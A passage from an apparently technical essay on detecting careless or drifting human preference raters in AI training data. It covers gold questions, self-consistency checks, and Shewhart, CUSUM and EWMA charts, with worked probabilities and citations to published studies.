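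One of Meta's reward models agreed with raters on 79.1% of the pairs they found significantly different and 54.5% of those they found nearly equal. If a fifth of all labels moved from the first group to the second, overall agreement would fall by about five points, even if raters were as careful as before. A CUSUM chart, which accumulates evidence of a change across checks, can allow for the difficulty of each item, but only if the company can estimate that difficulty well.

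Raters may revise their own standards without any new instructions. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In that study, people grading AI outputs changed their criteria as they saw more outputs, much as teachers adjust a marking scheme after reading a few essays.

How often bad items appear can also shift a person's threshold. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, participants began to count milder symptoms as mental illness when clear cases became rarer, although the effect was small. Feedback can reverse this shift. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. Those who received feedback became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare, and this caution carried over into the next set of images. Without feedback, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. *Effects of prevalence and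 feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes earlier research that found shifts in both directions.

Preference raters might therefore start rejecting milder faults as terrible answers become rare, while raters who are told their gold-question results might become more lenient. This is a guess, because none of these experiments involved preference labels, but a company that changes how much feedback it gives raters should watch for a shift in how strictly they judge.

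### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term "rater-state bias" for the possible effect of stressful work on raters' preferences. They suggest that people under sustained distress may come to favour answers that comfort the user immediately over answers that move on to practical help. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. In one of their examples, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift.

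Those numbers are illustrative, but data do show that many content moderators and people who label harmful material have worked under severe strain, with disturbing content, high daily volumes and little support. There is little direct evidence that preference raters work in similar conditions. The mathematics shows only that averaging would not remove a consistent shift, if one exists.

The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan would compare three versions of an open AI model, and it could not show whether raters caused any difference. A direct test would need vendors' records to check whether raters choose comforting answers more often after more exposure to distressing material. They accept that the hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after adjusting for topic, model version and instructions. For now, the hypothesis supports recording workloads and breaks,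 but it does not adequately explain any particular alarm.

### Telling a shared shift from an individual one

A company can separate most of these cases with a short procedure:

1. Before the project starts, save a large pool of items, each with its request and both answers. Include some gold questions, and mix items from the pool into every rater's work at random.
2. Record which answer the rater chose separately from whether the rater rejected both.
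3. Keep a dated list of changes to instructions, models, pay, schedules and feedback.
4. When a rater triggers an alarm, compare that person's change on the saved items with the average change of all the other raters over the same period.

| This rater on saved items | Other raters on saved items | Most likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Stable | The rater has changed | Talk to the rater |
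| Changed | Changed by a similar amount | A shared shift | Check the dated list |
| Stable | Stable | The ordinary items have changed | Check the new requests and models |

The company should also wait briefly before acting on an individual alarm, in case the rest of the group is changing too. Li (2026) tested a similar rule on AI judges in *Who Drifted*, where a falling score can mean a worse chatbot or a stricter judge. The judge regularly rescored a fixed set of items that people had already labelled. If its scores on those items triggered an alarm before the main alarm, or within a set window after it, the rule attributed the fall to the judge. With a window of 300 items, the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter judge had distorted the main results.

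The rule works only if the check on the fixed items is fast enough. That should be easier with raters, since a hundred of them, at fifty checks each, together produce 5,000 checks a week.

Subtracting the group's change also hides carelessness that all raters share. If a pay cut leads every rater to flip a coin on half the items, each rater's change is about the same as the group's, so the adjusted change stays near zero. The company therefore also needs an unadjusted chart of the whole group's pass rate on gold questions, which in this case would fall from 90% to 70%.

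## What a checked label reveals when there is no correct answer

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% on gold questions is easy to see in thousands of checks on a whole vendor. It is harder to see in a single rater, who completes about fifty checks a week, because careful and careless raters both pass some checks and fail others. How soon a company can tell a careful rater from a careless one depends on how much evidence each check provides.

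### Care or a coin flip

In the model of Liu and colleagues, a rater judges each item with care with probability η, the commitment level, and otherwise flips a coin. Careful people can still disagree, since some prefer the rhymed goldfish poem and others prefer the joke. Let p be the share of careful people who prefer answer A, and p_e the probability that an expert auditor prefers it. A careful rater agrees with the expert when both choose A or both choose B:

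careful agreement = p × p_e + (1 − p)(1 − p_e) = (1 + c) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

A coin flip matches the expert's choice half the time, whatever the expert prefers. Weighting the two cases by η and 1 − η, and writing c̄ for the average of c over all items, gives

agreement rate = η(1 + c̄)/2 + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + c̄η) / 2

c̄ measures how clear the items are to both raters and experts. If everyone prefers the same answer, c is 1. If 90% of careful raters and 90% of experts prefer it, c is 0.64. At 60%, c is only 0.04, so a careful rater agrees with the expert barely more often than someone who clicks at random. c can also be negative. If 70% of careful raters prefer an answer that only 30% of experts prefer, a careful rater agrees with the expert 42% of the time, less often than someone who clicks at random. A company that dismissed the lowest scorers on such items would lose its careful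 raters.

On a gold question the official answer takes the expert's place, so p_e is 1 and c is 2p − 1. Careful raters in the running example pass 90% of gold questions, which makes c̄ equal to 0.8:

pass rate = 0.5 + 0.4η

Setting η to 1, 0.5 and 0 gives the familiar pass rates of 90%, 70% and 50%.

The pass rate depends only on the product of c̄ and η, so it cannot separate them. A rater who passes 70% may be careless on half of a clear set of questions (c̄ = 0.8) or fully careful on a less clear set (c̄ = 0.4). Cai and Li describe the same problem for chatbot users. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive when only 60% of attentive people prefer that model, or attentive on one item in five when all of them do. They suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of items to estimate how clear the choice is. With fifty items and a true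 rate of 90%, the estimate would have a standard error of about four points.

Detecting a fall in η is easier than measuring η, because the company doesn't need to know η or c̄ exactly. If the gold questions always come from the same pool and the rater's standards don't change, c̄ stays the same, so a lasting fall in the pass rate means that η has fallen.

### How much evidence one check carries

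A rater who is careless on half the items fails 30% of gold questions, and a careful one fails 10%. A failure is therefore three times as likely from the careless rater, while a pass is slightly less likely (70% against 90%). The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average strength of this evidence per check when the rater really has become careless. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of each of these ratios and average them, weighting each result by how often the careless rater produces it:

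0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.154

This evidence is measured in nats, which add up across independent checks. A total of 4.6 nats means that the careless rater would be 100 times as likely as the careful one to produce the observed results. Each gold question contributes 0.154 nats, so reaching that total takes about 30 gold questions. If one label in twenty is a gold question, the rater will have produced about 600 labels by then.

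Ordinary comparisons carry much less evidence. Suppose that 84% of careful people prefer the same answer to a typical pair, so that two of them agree 73% of the time. If one of them becomes careless on half the items, agreement drops to 61.5%:

0.615 × ln(0.615 / 0.73) + 0.385 × ln(0.385 / 0.27) ≈ 0.031

In this example, one gold question provides about as much evidence as five agreement checks. Agreement falls by less than the gold-question pass rate does, and a disagreement is less suspicious than a failed gold question, because careful people agree on only 73% of these pairs. The difference in evidence would be larger for closer pairs.

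Agreement checks can make up for this because there are more of them. When a company buys several labels for every item, as NVIDIA did, it can compare each of a rater's 950 ordinary labels a week with another rater's. These comparisons yield about 30 nats, against 8 from the fifty gold questions. But this calculation assumes that the other rater is careful. If the other rater is careless on half the items, each comparison yields only 0.007 nats, and the weekly total falls below that of the gold questions. The clarity of ordinary items also changes whenever the models or the requests do, which makes a fall in agreement harder to interpret.

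### Why an expert audit takes hundreds of labels

The 100 to 500 inspected labels that Liu and colleagues calculated for an expert audit are a best case. An audit can go wrong by passing a careless rater or by failing a careful one. If the auditor inspects n labels, and D is the divergence between the two kinds of rater on each label, then the two error rates together satisfy

sum of error rates ≥ ½ × exp(−n × D)

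No method of judging the labels can beat this limit, even if the auditor knows exactly what share of careful people would prefer each answer, which no real expert knows.

The number of labels an auditor needs depends heavily on how close the pairs are. The table uses the formula to show how many labels it takes to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful on 80% of items, with the two error rates adding up to no more than 10%. All the pairs in each row are equally clear.

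| Careful people who prefer the same answer | Fewest labels the auditor must inspect |
|---|---|
| 95% | 28 |
| 75% | about 250 |
| 60% | about 1,940 |

In three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), the two answers in most pairs are close in quality. In the fourth, Skywork, one answer is usually clearly better, and an audit needs far fewer labels. These figures are approximate because Liu and colleagues had to use reward models or existing ratings to estimate how close the answers were, and the ratings in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4.

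Most real audits are less efficient than this because the expert gives one label per item and the company counts only how often the two labels match. The error in the estimate of η then shrinks no faster than 1/(c̄√n). If c̄ halves, the auditor needs four times as many labels for the same precision.

### Showing a rater the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues prefer the self-consistency check, which compares raters with themselves. It needs no expert, and an unusual taste doesn't count against a rater who applies it consistently. A rater who flips a coin gives the same label twice half the time. A careful rater may also change their mind, and Liu and colleagues write the chance of this as δ/2. The two labels then match at the rate

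η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

Here, 1 − δ plays the same role as c̄ in an audit. Liu and colleagues mostly assume that δ is 0.02, so a careful rater repeats the same label 99% of the time. A rater who is careless on half the items does so 74.5% of the time, and each repeat gives 0.61 nats, four times as much as a gold question. When δ is 0.2, the highest value they tried, a repeat gives exactly as much as a gold question in the running example.

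People may be much less consistent than that on matters of taste. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two people unknowingly labelled some phrases twice. One gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%, and in a later set of phrases both did so 80% of the time. They agreed with each other on 74% of the main set and 69% of the later one, so each was only a little more consistent with themselves than with the other.

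These figures don't translate directly into δ. The two labelers could answer "annoying", "legitimate" or "unsure", and they labeled most phrases legitimate, so even inattentive labels would often have matched. But if careful preference raters gave the same answer again 80% of the time, a repeated item would yield only 0.06 nats. A vendor should measure how often a few trusted raters repeat their own answers before relying on this check.

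| Check | Careful rater | Careless on half the items | Nats per check | Checks needed for 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair, δ = 0.02 | 99% match | 74.5% match | 0.61 | 8 |
| Gold question | 90% pass | 70% pass | 0.154 | 30 |
| Repeated pair, δ = 0.4 | 80% match | 65% match | 0.061 | 76 |
| Agreement on an ordinary pair | 73% agree | 61.5% agree | 0.031 | 148 |

### Choosing gold questions

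A gold question needs a clear answer, or a failure may only reflect a difference in taste. It also has to look like the ordinary items, or raters can spot the checks and save their effort for them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive both criteria from a model of raters who earn a bonus for passing, and suggest using a few tens to a hundred gold questions.

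They find candidates with a reward model, which estimates the probability that people would prefer each answer in a pair. The company keeps the pairs for which this probability is closest to 0 or 1. Because the candidates come from the ordinary items, they look the same to a rater. In most of the six preference datasets the researchers tested, the reward model's choice matched the existing label more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. That is close to the 90% pass rate in the running example, but some candidates still have a doubtful official answer. The researchers recommend that human experts check the list.

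They then tested how much the appearance of gold questions matters with 90 people on Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence identifying each as an attention check and giving the answer to select.

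| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed both | Accuracy, people who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated good raters from poor ones better, but the experiment is too small to show that this was more than luck. Each person's accuracy comes from only seven pairs. Even if the groups who passed and failed had been ideal sizes, chance would typically move the gap between the two differences by about five points, and the observed gap is 4.1. There were also only two gold questions, so someone who clicks at random passes both a quarter of the time. The argument for realistic questions is therefore mainly common sense, since a person who is skimming can notice a sentence that begins "This is an attention check" and then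 go back to skimming.

The reward model had given the official answer a probability above 99.99% on both gold questions. Questions this easy work well if careless raters answer at random, because a rater who does that on half the items will fail a quarter of them. They are less useful if careless raters instead read quickly, because a quick reader will still notice that one answer explains how to hide a weapon in a car exhaust, and will go wrong mainly on close pairs. Liu and colleagues also describe this second kind of carelessness, which shrinks the gap between two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

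Suppose that a hurried rater's gaps are all half the normal size. The table compares this rater with a careful one.

| Pair | Careful rater picks the better answer | Hurried rater picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 84% | 70% |
| Fairly clear gold question | 90% | 75% |
| Very easy gold question | 99.99% | 99% |

The hurried rater's ordinary labels, at 70%, are almost as poor as those of someone who flips a coin on half the items (67%). But the same rater gets only one in a hundred very easy gold questions wrong, which most companies would treat as a slip. A pool of gold questions should therefore include some on which about one careful rater in ten disagrees with the official answer.

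### Raters who pass the wrong check

A rater who always picks the longer answer scores 100% on repeated pairs, higher than a careful rater who sometimes has second thoughts. On gold questions, this rater's score depends entirely on how the company chose them. The rater scores 90% and looks careful if the longer answer is correct in 90% of the questions, but scores 70% and looks careless if it is correct in only 70%. The company can prevent this by making the shorter answer correct in half of the gold questions, so that the rater scores only 50%. Similarly, swapping the order of the two answers when a pair is repeated identifies a rater who always clicks on the left, because that rater's two labels will never match.

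Agreement checks fail when many raters share the same bad habit. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* examined public preference datasets, some with human raters and some with AI judges. The raters tended to favour answers that use "rather than" to contrast two things, although the paper's two readers found about one in ten such uses in 2026 papers annoying. If most of a vendor's raters pick the answer with such phrases, or simply the longer one, they will agree with each other and a careful rater will disagree with them. A company that removes raters who often disagree with the majority could then remove its best ones.

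Using a reward model to check raters has a similar weakness. It can grade every label at almost no cost, but it learned its preferences from earlier labels and has the same tendencies. Open reward models favoured the same "rather than" phrases. On pairs where only 30% of careful people would agree with the reward model, a careful rater agrees with it 30% of the time, someone flipping coins agrees 50% of the time, and a rater who has learned to copy its preferences agrees every time. Raters who have a chatbot do their work may also score well. A reward model is more useful for finding candidate gold questions, because people can check its choices before they are used.

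Companies can also record how a rater works, including time spent on each item, scrolling, mouse movements and switches to another window. This data is available for every label and requires no correct answer. It might reveal a rater who copies every item into a chatbot, whom gold questions would probably miss. But it is only indirectly related to quality. The Visual Genome voters, for example, sped up without losing accuracy.

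Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, measured how much such traces add. They recorded 106 Mechanical Turk workers as they made 3,984 judgments about whether a web page was relevant to a search. Their best model based on traces alone was right 68% to 69% of the time when predicting whether a judgment matched an expert's. Always guessing a match would have been right 65.6% of the time. A model that instead used each worker's past accuracy was right 69.6% of the time, and combining the two raised this only to 70.3%. The main advantage of the traces is that they work just as well for newcomers, who have no record of past accuracy.

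*Instrumenting the Crowd*, by Rzeszotarski and Kittur, reports more encouraging results. They predicted the quality of people's work from traces alone in three jobs on Mechanical Turk. The correlation between predicted and actual quality was 0.59 for tagging images, 0.33 for picking out nouns from a list and 0.26 for answering questions about a text. Even the highest correlation leaves about two-thirds of the variation in quality unexplained.

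When Rzeszotarski and Kittur added the worker's identity to their model's inputs for the noun tasks, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.89. Only 21 people had completed the 185 tasks, so the model could usually learn from the same person's other work. That work predicted the quality of a person's next task far better than their mouse movements did.

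## Shewhart and CUSUM charts on a rater's record

Flagging a rater after three failures in a row ignores most of the evidence in the rater's record. Shewhart and CUSUM charts, which come from factory quality control, use more of it. A Shewhart chart compares each batch of checks separately with a fixed limit, while a CUSUM chart keeps a running total of the evidence.

### Judging each batch alone

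Suppose a company groups a rater's gold questions into batches of twenty. A careful rater answers 18 of the 20 correctly on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.34. A Shewhart chart conventionally sets its lower limit three standard deviations below the average, at 13.98, so it signals whenever a batch has 13 or fewer correct answers.

A careful rater scores 13 or lower in 0.24% of batches, which gives one false alarm in about 420 batches, or 8,400 gold questions. A rater who answers fifty gold questions a week would take more than three years to answer that many. A rater whose accuracy has fallen to 70% scores 13 or lower in 39% of batches, so the alarm comes after an average of 2.55 batches, or 51 gold questions. An alarm after three failures in a row has the same delay but produces more than seven times as many false alarms. If one question in twenty is gold, the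 rater will have produced about 1,020 labels by the time the alarm comes. If the change comes partway through a batch, the average delay is a few gold questions longer.

Smaller drops in accuracy take much longer to detect. A rater who is careless on a quarter of the items passes 80% of gold questions and scores 13 or lower in only 8.7% of batches, so detection takes about 231 gold questions, or 4,620 labels, on average.

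Much of this delay is avoidable. Suppose four batches in a row contain 15, 14, 15 and 14 correct answers. None reaches the limit, so the chart does not signal. Yet a careful rater would score 15 or lower in four straight batches only about three times in a million. Bourazas explains in university lecture slides that judging only the current observation works well for large, abrupt shifts but ignores useful information from the recent past.

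Larger batches recover some of that information. With batches of fifty, the three-sigma limit is 38 correct answers. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 173 gold questions instead of 231, and false alarms come only about once every 16,000 questions. But if a rater starts clicking at random, the company learns nothing until all fifty results are in, whereas a batch of twenty would expose the rater 94% of the time.

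### Adding up the evidence

E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954. It needs no batches, because it updates a total after every check. The company first decides which fall it most wants to detect. If that is a fall from 90% to 70%, each answer gets a weight equal to the natural logarithm of how much likelier it is from the careless rater than from the careful one:

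wrong answer: ln(0.3 / 0.1) = +1.10

right answer: ln(0.7 / 0.9) = −0.25

The chart adds the weight of each new answer to the total and replaces any negative result with zero:

new total = max(0, old total + weight of the new answer)

The CUSUM chart signals when the total reaches a threshold, h. On average, the total falls by 0.116 per check for a careful rater, until it reaches zero, and rises by 0.154 per check for a careless one. The second figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the careless rater's distribution of check results from the careful rater's.

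Here is how the total changes over eight checks.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Total | 0 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.69 | 1.44 | 2.54 | 3.64 |

These four failures bring the rater's total to a little over half the alarm threshold of 6.9. Three more failures in a row would trigger an alarm, and fifteen right answers in a row would bring the total back to zero.

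The reset at zero prevents a good record from hiding a later decline. Without it, a careful rater's total would be about −116 after 1,000 checks. If the rater then became careless on half the items, the total would take about 750 checks to return to zero, during which the rater would produce 15,000 labels.

### How much sooner the alarm comes

The threshold controls the balance between false alarms and delay. A standard approximation for the chart tuned to 70% is

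average run length ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.116

average delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / 0.154

The CUSUM chart matches the Shewhart chart's 8,400 gold questions between false alarms when h is about 6.89. The second formula then gives a delay of about 38 gold questions, or 760 labels, compared with 51 gold questions for the Shewhart chart. A CUSUM chart tuned to a fall to 80% has weights of +0.69 and −0.12 and a threshold of about 5.75. Its delay is about 107 gold questions, less than half the Shewhart chart's 231.

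These figures are approximate because the formulas assume that the total lands exactly on the threshold, but a failure adds 1.10 at once, so the total usually overshoots. An exact calculation is possible for a chart with simpler weights, which adds 4 points for each failure, subtracts 1 for each pass, and raises an alarm at 22 points. These weights are close to the ratio of 1.10 to −0.25. The chart gives a false alarm every 7,840 checks on average and detects a fall to 70% after 38 checks, so the approximation is good enough here. Points are also easier to explain to a rater than logarithms.

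The table compares the average delays of the three kinds of chart at roughly the same rate of false alarms. The CUSUM delays apply when the chart's total was zero at the time of the change.

| Pass rate falls to | Shewhart, batches of 20 | CUSUM with +4 and −1 points | CUSUM tuned to that fall (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 231 checks (4,620 labels) | 138 checks (2,760 labels) | 107 checks (2,140 labels) |
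| 70% | 51 checks (1,020 labels) | 38 checks (760 labels) | 38 checks (760 labels) |
| 50% | 21 checks (420 labels) | 15 checks (300 labels) | 14 checks (280 labels) |

CUSUM's advantage over the Shewhart chart is largest for small falls and modest for large ones. It also doesn't depend much on guessing the size of the fall correctly. The points chart is tuned to roughly 70%, but it still detects a fall to 80% much sooner than the Shewhart chart.

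A company could instead use the extra efficiency to reduce false alarms. If it raises the points threshold from 22 to 28, the delay after a fall to 70% is about 50 checks, the same as for the Shewhart chart, but the average run length is about 48,000 checks instead of 8,400.

Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, used a CUSUM chart to look for dishonest traders on Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace whose members rate one another. About 90% of the ratings there are positive, and Butt tuned the chart to detect a fall to 70%, so the weights are the same as above, but he used a lower threshold of 3.0. On gold questions, that threshold would cut the delay after a fall to 70% from 38 checks to about 17, but it would cause a false alarm about every 240 checks, or five weeks.

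Many of the traders could not reach even this low threshold, because at least half of them had no more than two ratings, and two negative ratings add up to only 2.20. Butt calculated that with so few ratings, even the best possible rule that looks at each trader separately would perform poorly. Raters who see only one or two gold questions pose the same problem, whichever chart is used.

### A moving average as a third option

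The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart is a compromise between the other two. It keeps an average in which older results count for less and less. If each new result gets a weight of 5%, the update is

new average = 0.05 × latest result + 0.95 × old average

where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The last fourteen checks then carry about half the total weight. For a careful rater, the average stays around 0.90 with a standard deviation of about 0.048, so a limit three standard deviations lower is 0.76. After a fall to 70%, the expected value of the average crosses that limit in about 25 checks.

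That delay isn't directly comparable with the 38 checks for CUSUM, because this limit doesn't give the same rate of false alarms. The company would have to use simulation to find one that does, since a bell curve is a poor fit for an average of so few passes and failures. EWMA is attractive mainly because it charts an estimate of the rater's recent pass rate, which a manager can read directly.

The two methods can also work together. Butt gave each trader a trust score that was a moving average of their ratings, with the newest weighted at 10%. Once the CUSUM chart raised an alarm, negative ratings counted three times as much as before and positive ones half as much. In tests with simulated attacks on the real network, the combined score ranked a random honest trader above a random dishonest one 74.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a simple moving average.

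### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides established

Page measured his chart by the mean time to a false alarm and the mean time to detect a change present from the first observation. He designed it on intuitive grounds and didn't prove it was the best possible rule. Such a proof is difficult partly because "best" is hard to define. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule with a given average run length has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change.

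Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed scoring each rule by its largest average delay across every possible moment of change and every possible run of results before it. A CUSUM total cannot fall below zero, so the worst case is a rater who becomes careless just after a good run, when the total is at zero and farthest from the alarm threshold. The delays of 38 and 107 checks are therefore worst-case averages. A rater whose total was 3 when the change came would usually trigger the alarm sooner.

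Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest possible one approaches 1 as the required average run length grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, extended this to any required run length. If CUSUM's threshold gives exactly that run length, no other rule that meets the requirement has a shorter worst-case delay. Another chart can therefore be better only if the company judges delay differently or adds information such as the prior probability of a change.

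The theory also gives a rule of thumb, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) derives for several detection methods:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / divergence per check

For 8,400 checks between false alarms and a divergence of 0.154, this approximation gives a delay of 59 checks. That is well above the 38 from the more precise formula, because the approximation is accurate only for very long run lengths. It is more useful for comparisons. Doubling the time between false alarms adds only ln(2) / 0.154, or about 4.5 checks, to the delay. Halving the divergence, for instance by choosing unclear gold questions, roughly doubles the delay. A company that wants faster alarms therefore gains more from better gold questions than from tolerating more false alarms.

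The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is a well-known alternative to CUSUM. CUSUM uses only the evidence for a change from the best-fitting starting point, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence from all possible starting points. According to *Beyond boundaries*, CUSUM has a shorter average detection delay when the change comes early in the record, and Shiryaev–Roberts has a shorter one when it comes late.

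All these proofs assume that the company knows the pass rate before and after the change, that the checks are independent, that the change is abrupt and lasting, and that the chart uses the right kind of probability distribution. Butt found that a CUSUM chart designed for bell-shaped data did worse on Bitcoin-OTC than a simple moving average, because 56% of all ratings were +1. Reducing each rating to positive or not positive kept 86% of the information in one type of attack and matched the chart's assumptions exactly. A company that fed verdicts on a six-step scale into a chart designed for bell-shaped data could have the same problem. Gold questions avoid it because they produce only passes and failures.

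### A baseline from too few checks

A company has to estimate how well each rater does when working carefully. Suppose a rater passes 45 of the first 50 gold questions, and the company sets the baseline at 90%. The standard error of that estimate is about four percentage points. A careful rater whose true pass rate is 85% has a 22% chance of passing at least 45.

If the true rate is 85%, the CUSUM chart with a threshold of 22 gives a false alarm every 580 checks instead of every 7,840, or about every twelve weeks instead of every three years. The Shewhart chart is affected somewhat less, with a false alarm every 910 checks. CUSUM is more sensitive to this error because it accumulates any small, persistent difference from the baseline, including one caused by a mistake in the baseline itself.

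Collecting more checks before setting the baseline makes it more precise, but reducing the standard error to two percentage points takes 225 gold questions, and the rater will have produced 4,500 labels by then. The vendor's overall pass rate is available sooner, but even careful raters differ in accuracy, so it is the wrong baseline for many of them.

Another solution is to look for a change within the record itself, which requires no baseline. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) do this in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*. After each new result, their method splits the record at every possible point and compares the failure rates on either side using Fisher's exact test. For example, suppose a rater failed five of the first fifty checks and fifteen of the next fifty. If the failure rate had not changed, five or fewer of the twenty failures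 would fall in the first half only about 1% of the time. The method signals a change if the evidence at the strongest split exceeds a limit. This limit has to be much stricter than 1% because the method tries many splits and repeats the search after every check.

Ross and colleagues found suitable limits by simulating a million records of 2,000 results each. They used a failure rate of 50%, which produces the most false alarms, so the limits are cautious for other rates. When they aimed for an average run length of 500, the actual average for a process with a 10% failure rate was 529 or 589, depending on how much they smoothed the results. In their simulations, the method performed about as well as a CUSUM chart given both failure rates in advance.

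A chart can reveal that a rater has become careless only if the record contains enough earlier careful work for comparison, and ten checks are too few.

Other statisticians have studied the same problem in more general settings. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average run length to false alarm for surveillance schemes*, give a method for building detectors when part of the baseline is unknown, and conditions for estimating how often they give false alarms. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, reverses the usual approach by fixing the detection delay and then making false alarms as rare as possible. This may suit a buyer of labels better, because the buyer can know how many labels from a careless rater are tolerable, say 1,000, long before knowing any rater's exact baseline.

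### Slow declines and bad weeks

Raters may lose interest gradually. Suppose a rater's pass rate falls by one percentage point a week, from 90% to 70%. The CUSUM chart tuned to 70% starts to rise on average only once the pass rate drops below 81.4%, which happens in the ninth week. By then the rater has produced more than 8,000 labels of declining quality. An earlier alarm would require an unlucky run of failures.

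JMP's statistical software manual *CUSUM Control Charts* still recommends CUSUM for gradual drift, and CUSUM has an advantage over a chart that judges each batch alone. A CUSUM chart responds earlier when it is tuned to a smaller fall. If it is tuned to a pass rate of 80%, its total starts to rise on average once the true pass rate drops below about 85.5%, which happens in the fifth week for this rater.

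A chart can miss a gradual decline if the company updates the baseline too often. If the company recalculates the baseline every week from the previous four weeks, the baseline declines along with the rater. In this example, the current week would always be only 2.5 points below the baseline, a gap too small for any practical chart to detect with fifty checks a week. Keeping the original baseline avoids this problem, but the company then has to revise it whenever it introduces a new set of gold questions.

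The opposite problem arises when a rater's results come in good and bad spells, as those of two busy crowd workers seemed to. Suppose a rater passes 95% of gold questions in three weeks out of four and 75% in the fourth, for an average of 90%. If each batch of twenty questions falls within a single week, a batch in a bad week has a 21% chance of triggering an alarm on the Shewhart chart. This rater triggers an alarm about every 370 questions, compared with every 8,400 for a rater with the same average whose failures are independent.

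CUSUM has the same weakness, because failures cluster in bad spells, with fewer right answers between them to bring the total down. The company may well want to know about bad weeks, but the chart is meant to detect lasting change, and it would be a mistake to talk to the rater about a bad week as if it were a permanent decline.

Comparing a rater's weekly pass rates shows whether failures cluster in bad spells. With fifty independent checks a week and a constant 90% chance of passing each one, the weekly pass rate has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. For the rater with one bad week in four, it is about 9.6 points. A company that finds such a large spread can set the threshold by running the chart on the rater's past record in its original order and counting the alarms. Shuffling the results first would break up the bad spells and make the chart look far more reliable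 than it is.

### When some questions are harder

Harder gold questions can also set off an alarm. If careful raters pass only 80% of a new set, the points chart will flag them after about 138 checks on average, or in less than three weeks. Comparing each answer with the pass rate expected for that question solves this problem.

Hospitals have used such a chart to monitor deaths and complications, since a surgeon who takes on sicker patients will lose more of them without being less skilled. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) traces the method to work by Steiner and colleagues in 2000. Each patient has their own expected probability of a bad outcome, and the chart tests whether every patient's odds of one have risen by the same fixed factor. For a rater, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% on gold questions multiplies the odds of an error by 3.9.

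For raters, the coin-flip model of carelessness suggests different weights. If a careful rater fails a question with probability p, someone who is careless on half the items fails it with probability p/2 + 1/4. The weights are then

wrong answer: ln((p/2 + 1/4) / p)

right answer: ln((3/4 − p/2) / (1 − p))

| Careful raters who pass | Rater careless on half the items passes | Wrong / right, coin-flip model | Wrong / right, fixed increase in odds |
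|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 74% | +2.56 / −0.28 | +1.29 / −0.06 |
| 90% | 70% | +1.10 / −0.25 | +1.10 / −0.25 |
| 70% | 60% | +0.29 / −0.15 | +0.73 / −0.62 |

The two sets of weights are the same for a question that 90% of careful raters pass, but differ a lot for easier and harder ones. In the coin-flip model, one wrong answer to a very easy question counts as much as nine wrong answers to a hard one, because a careful rater would almost never miss the easy question. The hospital model weights the two much more equally. A company should choose the weights to match the kind of carelessness it expects. If raters hurry through the answers but don't choose at random, neither set is quite right.

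If the expected pass rates are correct, a careful rater's total tends to fall on every question, however hard. A month of hard questions therefore no longer triggers an alarm by itself. The total changes more slowly, because hard questions provide little evidence either way.

The expected pass rates usually come from earlier raters' answers. If 100 careful raters have answered a question whose true pass rate is 90%, the estimated rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. These errors partly cancel out across questions. But if many of the earlier raters were careless, the estimates will be too low for almost every question, and the chart will not flag current raters as readily as it should.

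### False-alarm limits with fewer assumptions

The company needs a good model of normal behaviour to work out how often most charts will give false alarms. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a family of methods that guarantee a minimum average run length without assuming independent results or a constant pass rate.

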